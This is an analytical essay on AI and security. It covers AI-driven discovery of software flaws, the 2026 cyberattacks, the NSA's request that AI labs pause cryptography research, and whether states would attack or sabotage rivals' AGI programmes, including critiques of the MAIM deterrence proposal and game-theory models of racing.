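Most of these tests measure how well a model can exploit a flaw that somebody has pointed out. It is much less clear that Mythos was a big advance in finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the partners had just received a great deal of free computing for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing.

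The most useful comparison is curl, a widely used program for transferring data, because its maintainers had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos mainly raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. These improvements are still valuable because someone has to check every report.

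### Repairing what AI finds

As AI finds more software flaws, there are more to repair and more for attackers to choose from. How much this helps attackers is uncertain. If they kept exploiting the same share of known flaws, doubling the number of known flaws would double the number exploited. But if AI mostly found flaws that attackers don't care about, that share would fall and the number of attacks might hardly change.

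Large companies have sped up their repairs, and some now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

Small open-source projects have fewer people for this work. Many rely on volunteers, who have to confirm each flaw, write a patch and check that it breaks nothing else. System owners then have to install each patch, and attackers can exploit the flaw on systems whose owners are slow to do so, as they did with Exchange servers in 2021.

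### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes their phrase "a limited window". Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the signatories also saw an opportunity, hoping that decisive use of this "defenders' window" could make the digital world much safer.

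The attacks came soon afterwards, though officials were unsure of this at first. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, although experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of known flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It may have received more reports in between. The two statements could also both be right, because the attackers were not using the newly discovered flaws.

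The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. They combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with commercial models bought through illegal resellers, which made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. One of the hacking programs was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks that established security practices still work, but that organisations neglecting the basics now have less room for error. Project Glasswing could have done little for those organisations, since it was looking for unknown flaws. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks more than the attackers' goals.

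According to Martin, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned in June that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence within months. The timing was about right, but in the autumn the NCSC mostly saw familiar attacks carried out faster.

### Should the labs stop breaking codes?

A programmer can often repair a software flaw in days, but replacing an encryption method takes years because banks, browsers and governments all rely on the same few. If one of those methods fails, a patch can't stop spies from reading encrypted messages they have already stored.

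In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing its work on using AI to find cryptographic weaknesses. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. These attacks did not threaten systems in use. But tests of unreleased models at Anthropic and, separately, at OpenAI also turned up weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that internet users depend on, and the two companies told the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google had made similar progress to a lesser extent. None of the three companies had broken the encryption, but they thought it plausible that they could with enough computing power.

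The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and helps protect American systems, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the request was for any further work to go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results from the labs.

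Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic had held off on such work since October and that Google had nearly halted its own in November. VandeHei thinks it is unclear whether every lab complied. The NSA is also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first.

On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that relies on different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards. The companies, which had restricted access to the findings, also said they would move their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

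Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in research, and cited an argument against slowing it. But they were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In practice, these safeguards could restrict much of the research that a pause would have covered.

They cited an argument by Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with the security agencies, but not slower research. People trust a code because experts have spent years failing to break it, and nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption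 products, so she has a stake in public confidence in encryption, but her point about testing is standard in the field.

The dispute depends largely on how soon others would find the same weaknesses. The Reuters story cited some estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and the pause at Anthropic had lasted nearly two months. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the warning that American research could give. But if others would need years, or could get the results only by stealing them, more research would create the danger it is meant to reveal. Nobody outside the labs and the agencies has the evidence to tell which is the case.

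The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The US government tried and failed to control encryption software in the 1990s. Control may be easier for a while this time, because the work requires models that only a few companies have. But a temporary pause is most useful if everyone else replaces their encryption while it lasts, and the pause at Anthropic began weeks before the NSA told the public to hurry.

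### Who gains from early access?

Large technology companies were the first to benefit from Glasswing, and several of them, including Amazon and Google, have also invested in Anthropic. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Glasswing a "differential access program" for a few major firms, although it has since grown. Starting with large companies was reasonable because a repair to Windows or a web browser helps everyone who installs it, although it helps much less at a hospital with old equipment and no staff free to update it.

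Defenders also have to be more careful with AI than attackers do. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, has warned about this (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A criminal loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake in somebody else's network, but a hospital that lets an agent change its live systems could shut down a ward.

Anthropic gained publicity and customers who would pay for Mythos after the free credits ran out. It also used the announcement to argue that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, the same position it takes on chip exports. But it gave up wider sales of its best model for a time, and few companies in the AI boom have held back a product this way.

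The NSA would gain more from seeing code-breaking research first, since it could use a weakness before anyone else repaired it. But it issued its December warning sooner than the companies expected, which suggests that it has not so far held back warnings for this purpose.

A head start in finding flaws helps defenders more if attackers later find the same ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, defenders find 100 of them, and attackers with an equally good model find 100 some months later. If each side finds flaws at random, only about 10 will be the same, so the attackers will have about 90 left even if the defenders fix all of theirs. If similar models tend to find similar flaws, the overlap might be 80, which would leave the attackers 20. But if the defenders have fixed only 10 of the flaws they found, the attackers will have at least 90 in either case.

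The head start is already shrinking. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It is in the same class as Mythos, but its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A model seven months ahead of the trend in April would be about average for a leading model by November. On 1 December Britain's NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had just solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built, although the institute had planted no flaw for them to find. The NCSC wants organisations to connect less of their equipment to the internet and to install patches within hours.

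Defenders probably still have some time before most criminals can use models this good. The open models that attackers rely on are months behind the best closed ones, and Kimi K3, one of the strongest, did poorly in its hacking test. But the attackers of autumn 2026 didn't need the best models because so many known flaws were still unpatched. Owners can fix those flaws without waiting for Mythos to find new ones.

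## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

Some people think AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting dominance over all other states, which the United States never got from its atomic monopoly. If they are right, a government that expected to lose the race to AGI might consider attacking its rival's laboratories and data centres.

Enthusiasts expect AGI to bring military and cyber power that other states cannot resist, defences that could stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics, according to Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation. His essay appears in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

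The case for attacking rests on four claims:

1. A rival is close to building AGI.
2. AGI would give the rival a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The rival cannot credibly promise not to use that advantage.
4. An attack can stop the rival at a price worth paying.

A leader who accepted all of them would have a strong reason to attack. The attack would be preventive, although some writers on AI call it preemptive.

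### Would anyone know that a rival was close?

The United States learned of the first Soviet bomb from radioactive dust, but a new AI model leaves no such trace, and even people who can test it disagree about what it can do. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four phases: the United States and China both pursue AGI, one of them gets close, one has it alone, and then both have it. The report warns that these phases might blur together, because AGI may not arrive at a single moment or in a way that outsiders can observe. A government waiting for a clear sign of AGI might never see one, or might mistake an ordinary improvement for one.

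Spying would help a state track a rival's AI progress. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American progress closely, partly because American projects probably cannot keep Chinese hackers out. But it also says influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Chinese leaders could therefore know exactly what an American laboratory was doing and see no reason for alarm.

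Rendall and colleagues think such disbelief may restrain leaders everywhere. Politicians have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, so they are less likely to start a war over it, but they may also be careless about losing control of it. This restraint could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to risk war if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems.

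The political scientist Sarah Kreps worries most about the long wait for AGI, when each government has to guess how much progress its rival has made. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and compares the wait to the years from 1945 to 1962, with their crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI arrived sooner, governments would spend less time guessing, as long as they could see one another's test results and roughly how much computing each project used. She also hopes that AGI would help leaders foresee how an opponent would react to sanctions or a blockade, so that misunderstandings would cause fewer crises.

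Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, worries about the speed of AI progress. In 2025 he expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to communicate, but countries' relative positions in AI could change within weeks or months. A government that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike before it could check its information. Brundage also points out that AI companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 the outside testing they described typically took a few days to a few weeks.

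Both dangers could be real, and whether a slow or fast approach is safer depends on how much speed adds to the risk. If a slow approach takes 15 years, with a 1 percent chance of an attack each year, the total risk is about 14 percent. An approach that takes two years is safer overall only if the yearly risk stays below about 7 percent. Kreps's argument also depends on companies and governments staying fairly open while they race, and she admits that a state hoping for a temporary lead might prefer secrecy. The slow approach may not even be possible. Rendall and colleagues report that estimates of the time left until AGI arrives have fallen quickly and that many people now expect it within a decade.

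### Would AGI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

James Fearon's commitment problem explains why a declining state might attack, but he doubts that AGI would cause the kind of decline that matters most. A country whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack doesn't need to match its rival's army or economy. North Korea, Fearon's example, has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. He compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, and the side that cares more may win.

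AGI would change this only if it made possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would need to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. Suppose an attacker must destroy 200 weapons and has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average two survive, and the chance of destroying them all is only about 13 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 percent for each weapon. The defender can make this harder by adding decoys, which are much cheaper than submarines. Kennedy faced a far smaller Soviet force in 1961, and the possibility that a few weapons would survive was enough to deter him from a first strike.

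Hackers might disable the enemy's communications instead, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. The defender could also disconnect its systems from outside networks and use codes printed on paper.

A perfect defence looks even less likely. Missiles can change course in flight or travel with decoys, and a country can deliver a bomb without a missile. Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, seems partly a response to American missile defences. Smugglers already get large quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders, and Fearon thinks a desperate state could do the same with small nuclear devices.

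Fearon allows some exceptions. AGI could help a country take disputed land at the edges of a rival's territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A country that could disable its enemy's military communications while protecting its own might gain a great deal for a short time. Fearon has no answer to AGI that could control people's minds, though he considers that fanciful.

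*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example that challenges his argument more strongly. If AI sped up research on detecting submarines tenfold by 2030, the following decade would bring a century's worth of progress. On its first patrol, the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would face detection technology fifty years ahead of what planners had expected it to face at the end of its service life.

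Fearon mentions that a state could protect its missile submarines by putting them in large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, where an enemy's submarine hunters could not follow. But rearranging a nuclear force takes years. If AI sped up research much more than construction, a deterrent could be weak for some time before its owner could repair it. That would create a window of vulnerability, even if Fearon is right about the long-run outcome. Rendall and colleagues also object to his doubts about whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence. A threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine.

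On balance, Fearon has the better argument for the next few years, at least for countries with well-protected arsenals. His argument implies that both sides have less reason to attack, because a nuclear power that falls behind in AI can still defend its vital interests, and the country that gets ahead still cannot safely attack it. The argument does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons.

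### What leaders believe

Mueller accepts that a disarming strike may be a fantasy but replies that leaders act on what they believe. In the late 1950s, American leaders built missiles in response to a Soviet force that hardly existed. A government could likewise attack a laboratory because it wrongly feared that a rival's AI threatened its deterrent.

Some evidence comes from RAND exercises in which participants advise a simulated national security adviser during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants who expected a large first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. This is unsurprising, but it suggests that people who know about security base their advice on how much a state would gain by being first.

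*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the same point to argue against racing. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If that is true, and states care above all about survival, then a country racing to build it should expect its rivals to consider war to stop it.

In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. They could tell policymakers how powerful AI may become, which might make an attack more likely, or they could mostly keep quiet and hope that AI brings stability when it arrives. Clark notes that most people would immediately say policymakers should know, but he considers that answer incomplete. Silence is risky too, because leaders who learned about the danger in the middle of a crisis would have the least time to think about it.

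American leaders' beliefs are hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins, but his government had allowed chip sales to China, which fits poorly with that belief.

### Could the rival promise restraint?

Even a rival with good intentions could not prove that it would show restraint once it had AGI. It could let inspectors count its chips, but software is easy to copy and hide. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments, but only after somebody had built it, when the most tempting moment to attack might already have passed.

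Still, Powell's condition for bargaining to fail, Δ(1 − d) > d, suggests that a commitment problem alone should not cause a war between nuclear powers. Here Δ is the shift in the probability of winning, and d is the fraction of everything in dispute that war would destroy. If war would destroy half, Δ would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so no increase in the rival's strength would make war the better choice.

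If fighting would destroy only 2 percent of the prize, however, a shift of just over 2 percentage points would be enough. Powell's formula describes wars that settle a dispute, so it applies only loosely to a hacking campaign or a fire at a power station. But it suggests that governments will find limited, deniable attacks much more tempting than open war.

### Could an attack stop the work?

A state could attack many parts of a rival's AI programme. Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, the models themselves, and the people who build or pay for them. An attacker could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs, assassins or threats.

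A state would struggle to do enough damage to stop a rival's AI project. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of relevant targets without nuclear weapons. Their intelligence about each other's projects is also too unreliable, and there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would do enough damage either. They find it hard to imagine a state going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as running computers in a warehouse.

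Past strikes on nuclear programmes offer an attacker little encouragement, since most caused delay and none hit a country that already had the bomb. Delaying a rival's AI would be worth more than delaying its nuclear programme if the attacker could use the time to take the lead. But a nuclear programme needs rare materials and large plants, while an AI company can keep copies of a trained model in many places. Attackers might do better to hit chip factories, which are few and take years to rebuild. However, many of the best are in Taiwan and supply American companies. Destroying the factories would also leave existing data centres running.

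Mueller points out that a low chance of success deters an attacker only if it has something to lose by trying. A government that can bribe an engineer or slip faulty code into a training run may therefore try even if it will probably fail, particularly if the victim cannot prove who did it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could even keep the peace, an idea it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

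A state that is behind may also prefer stealing a rival's AI to destroying it. Brundage notes that leading AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their models. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. A government with that plan has good reason not to attack American laboratories, since that would destroy what it hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

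### Data centres as targets in other wars

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran reportedly struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The strikes suggest that a large commercial data centre is an exposed target even in a country with modern air defences. They provide much less evidence about whether a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI.

Iran was already under attack, so it had much less to lose from retaliation than a country at peace. Attacking an American company's property in a neighbouring country was one way it could hurt the United States and its partners. Iran's enemies were not about to build AGI in the Gulf, and destroying a few buildings there would not have slowed the laboratories in California. Mueller distinguishes this kind of attack from one meant to stop a rival's AI, using the example of a possible war over Taiwan in which either side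 might attack the other's AI industry to put pressure on it or weaken its economy. Most bombings of nuclear plants also took place in wars that began for other reasons.

The two kinds of attack could still be connected. A government that would never start a war over AI might try to set its rival's programme back by several years once a war had begun. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would raise tensions over Taiwan in any case, because the island makes so many of the world's advanced chips.

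### How the doubts add up

The case for attacking requires all four claims to be true, so even moderate doubt about each one makes it weak. Suppose a leader sees a 50 percent chance that the rival is close to AGI, a 30 percent chance that AGI would make the rival dominant, a 50 percent chance that a dominant rival would be ruthless, and a 40 percent chance that an attack would prevent all this. Multiplied together, these give a 3 percent chance that attacking would prevent ruthless domination. If the leader considers such domination as bad as a nuclear war, the attack makes sense only if the risk of it causing one is below 3 percent.

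The figures are invented, but they show how quickly the answer could change. If an evident intelligence explosion raised the first three to 90, 80 and 80 percent, the attack would prevent domination in 23 percent of cases. A leader might then accept a considerable risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States ran such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis, and think it might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

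In their RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out variables that shape the pressure for preventive war, then consider how those variables apply to AGI and how the pressure might lead to war in three scenarios. They too conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the paper, applies the same finding to preventive attacks generally.

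The winner of the race to AGI is the more dangerous party, even though the loser has more to fear. A country that already has AGI has seen what it can do, so doubts about whether it is possible no longer hold the country back. It may also have better weapons and hackers. A country that is behind has to act on weaker evidence with weaker means. In Levy's terms, the leader has a better chance of winning with acceptable losses, and past preventive conflicts have mostly involved a dominant power and a rival that was still weak.

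The best historical test, the American atomic monopoly, suggests the opposite. The Soviet army's threat to Western Europe was enough to deter the United States from attacking to preserve its monopoly. A country with the only AGI would face a similar problem if its rival had nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash's finding is therefore best read as a comparison of two unlikely events. It is based on judgement about scenarios, because nobody has yet had a monopoly on AGI.

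### Racing and sabotage in two models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by RAND researchers, also uses game theory, but it leaves out attacks and studies whether two countries would hurry to build AGI. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a careful pace and a faster one that gives less weight to safety. Exactly one country builds AGI and gets a payoff of A. The other gets B, which is smaller than A if being first is an advantage.

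Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to win. If only one is careful, its chance of winning falls to x, which is less than one half. If either country hurries, both lose c, which stands for the harm from accidents, misuse, and conflict between great powers. The model therefore includes war only as part of a harm that both countries share.

When its rival is careful, a country that hurries gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The gain from hurrying is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table gives one country's average payoff for a small and a large value of c.

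| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| This country hurries, its rival is careful | 7 | 5 |
| This country is careful, its rival hurries | 3 | 1 |
| Both hurry | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, each country does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Both end up with 5, although both would have had 6 if they had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, a country prefers to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but it still hurries if it expects its rival to hurry. The countries can then avoid a race if each trusts the other to be careful, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress the need for ways to check what a rival is doing.

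They also consider a version that lasts for many rounds. In each round, there is a probability p that nobody builds AGI, and the countries meanwhile earn ordinary returns from AI. If each country chooses one pace and keeps to it, neither has a reason to abandon a careful pace when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

where C is the return per round when both are careful and F is the return to a country that hurries alone. With c at 1 and the other numbers as before, the expression in the second pair of brackets is 1. If p is 0.9, careful development has to earn only 0.11 more per round than hurrying. If p is 0.5, it has to earn 1 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI could arrive at any moment, although p stays fixed in the model, so its countries never see AGI getting closer.

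Some of the results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the model, two reckless projects do no more harm than one, so a country gains no safety by being careful once its rival has started to hurry. If a second reckless project added enough danger, a country could still benefit from being careful. The model also assumes that both countries have the same information, beliefs and possible gains. The United States and China may differ on all of these, particularly if China expects to do well by following. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that an advantage for the country in second place would change the game they model.

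*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds the option of sabotage. In the simplest version of the model, the American and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each country has an incentive to sabotage the other regardless of what its rival does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, and finds that each makes the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model also includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI that does not do what people intend.

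In both models, fear of a shared disaster can make cooperation worthwhile. Repeated play can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but it adds to the competition in Root's. Which model is more realistic depends on what each side actually expects to gain, and nobody has measured that.

Whether the record fits Root's prediction depends on what counts as sabotage. If American limits on chip exports and Chinese limits on rare earth exports count, mutual sabotage has already begun. But there is no public evidence that either country has wrecked the other's data centres or training runs, although both have capable hackers and have had years to try.

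### What happens when people play the game

Players in role-playing games sometimes attack to stop a rival's AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI. The game's developers said this concern had grown over time. Cutting off a rival's chip supplies slowed progress in the game but didn't stop it.

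Such games probably make attacks look more likely than they are. The players know from the start that AI will transform the world, so they don't share the disbelief that Rendall and colleagues expect of real leaders. Players also risk no lives by starting a war, and waiting makes the game dull. The games are more useful for showing which moves people think of when they believe they are losing.

CNAS wants the American government to run its own exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Intervention could mean anything from tighter export controls to an air strike, so recommending an exercise is not the same as recommending an attack. The report argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might find cheaper ways to do the same things. It also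 advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which seems to assume that the United States would still have options after losing the race. The exercise would be more realistic than most if players could choose those options too and if some of their intelligence about China's progress was wrong.

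## Proposals to make early attacks and grabs less tempting

A government considering an attack on a rival's AI programme can compare the expected benefit with its own losses from attacking, C, including any from retaliation. The expected benefit is the chance that the attack works, p, multiplied by the harm the government fears if it leaves the rival alone, F. If p is 0.4, F is 100 and C is 30, the expected benefit is 40, so the attack looks worthwhile.

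In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller divides the ways of discouraging such an attack into protecting, threatening and reassuring. In this example, protecting the programme works if it brings p below 0.3, threatening retaliation works if it raises C above 40, and reassuring the attacker works if it brings F below 75.

Cheap attacks are harder to discourage. If a hacking operation costs 1 and has a 5 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, its expected benefit is 5, so defenders would have to cut the chance of success below 1 percent to make it unprofitable. Threats do little to deter hackers who expect to stay hidden. Defenders also have to pay for protection before anyone attacks, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed.

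Mueller thinks governments should combine the approaches but warns that they can conflict. For example, a country cannot both make its data centres hard to hit and leave them exposed to reassure a rival. The best-known proposal favours leaving them exposed.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which a state can take increasingly severe measures against a rival. It first spies on the rival's AI projects. If it sees a bid for dominance, its hackers or agents can covertly sabotage a training run so that the finished model performs badly, much as Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges. It can then escalate to an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then to a physical strike on the data centre. As a last resort, it can threaten other things that the rival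 values.

A state that tried to dominate would therefore expect to lose its AI project before it could use it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, consider the threat believable because AI projects are exposed. Data centres give off too much heat to be easily put underground, and most laboratories have lax security. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to act whether or not the leading state can control its AI, since the rivals would be in danger either way.

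One proposal for reducing the risk of war is that governments tell one another in advance how they would escalate a conflict, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

Oscar Delaney of IAPS distinguishes MAIM as a prediction about how states will behave from MAIM as advice about what they should do. The prediction could be right even if the advice is bad. In a 2025 RAND commentary replying to the proposal, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr mostly criticize the advice.

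Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that halts its own project loses the same thing that an attack would destroy. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and halting leaves it with nothing. Even a 10 percent chance of finishing before the saboteurs succeed is worth 10, so the state carries on. But a state might be able to halt only its most dangerous work and keep ordinary AI worth 30, which an attack on its data centres would also destroy. Halting is then the better choice if the chance of successful sabotage is above 70 percent. MAIM could therefore deter a state if sabotage were reliable and everyone could tell the dangerous work from the rest.

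Hendrycks has proposed a threshold of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the original strategy did not define its red line precisely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an ambiguous line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is weak, however, because everyone would notice if a country's power grid failed, while a laboratory can hand its research over to machines one task at a time. Even the laboratory's own managers might not be sure when it had crossed the line.

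AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot observe one another's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. Even the best public estimate of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site is rough, and satellite photographs cannot show what the chips are computing. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years in most projections, and that inspections would help states agree on earlier thresholds.

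The RAND critics also feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race, since states would spy and prepare sabotage with or without MAIM. That is probably true, but an official policy of sabotage could still make the danger worse. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr notes that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent an attack. The leading state would have a reason to hurry, and its rival would have a reason to strike early on poor evidence, so MAIM could create the kind of closing window whose dangers it is meant to reduce.

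Mazarr thinks MAIM also reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither had to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison gives their case little support, because the 2025 strikes probably delayed the programme only briefly and left inspectors knowing less about it.

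### Preparing to survive an attack

In nuclear planning, a country rides out an attack if it can absorb it and still respond, so its leaders need not fire on an uncertain warning. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race to AGI goes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

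Resilience could include spare capacity, dispersed sites, and help from allies' data centres. These would make a rival's attack less likely to succeed. They could also make the country less fearful, because a government that expects to survive in second place has less reason to attack whoever is first.

Mazarr proposes something similar, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, and adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single advance makes one country dominant. If he is wrong, resilience will help much less. Frelinger and Mueller want a strategy that works on any path to AGI, but it is hard to prepare for weapons nobody has invented yet.

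The American government would also need the cooperation of the companies that own most of the data centres. Mueller expects them to resist giving up efficiency if they see no need for more protection. Companies like xAI, which brought in gas turbines rather than wait for the grid, seem unlikely to build spare data centres voluntarily.

Resilience and MAIM conflict most directly over hidden or heavily fortified data centres, which rivals might see as preparation for a bid for dominance. Governments could start with measures that conflict much less with MAIM, such as backup power for hospitals or better security for water systems, since these threaten nobody and also protect against criminals.

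### Promising not to use an advantage

Neither sabotage nor resilience removes the fear of what a rival would do with overwhelming power. The commitment problem suggests that promises will not remove it either, but Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think promises could reduce it enough to matter. They propose that the United States show it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI made this easy. They say governments should compare this option with the others, but do not claim it is the best.

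One method is costly signalling, in which a government does something that a government with worse intentions would lose too much by doing, or puts itself in a position where breaking its word would harm it. For example, it could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and foreign governments could punish it for breaking the promise.

The first difficulty is that power will shift. Suppose an aggressive government keeps its promise today because breaking it would gain 20 but lose 50 through damage to its reputation. If AI later raises the gain to 500, the government does better by promising now and breaking its word once the AI arrives. Other countries might by then be too weak to punish it. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the United States seemed to benefit.

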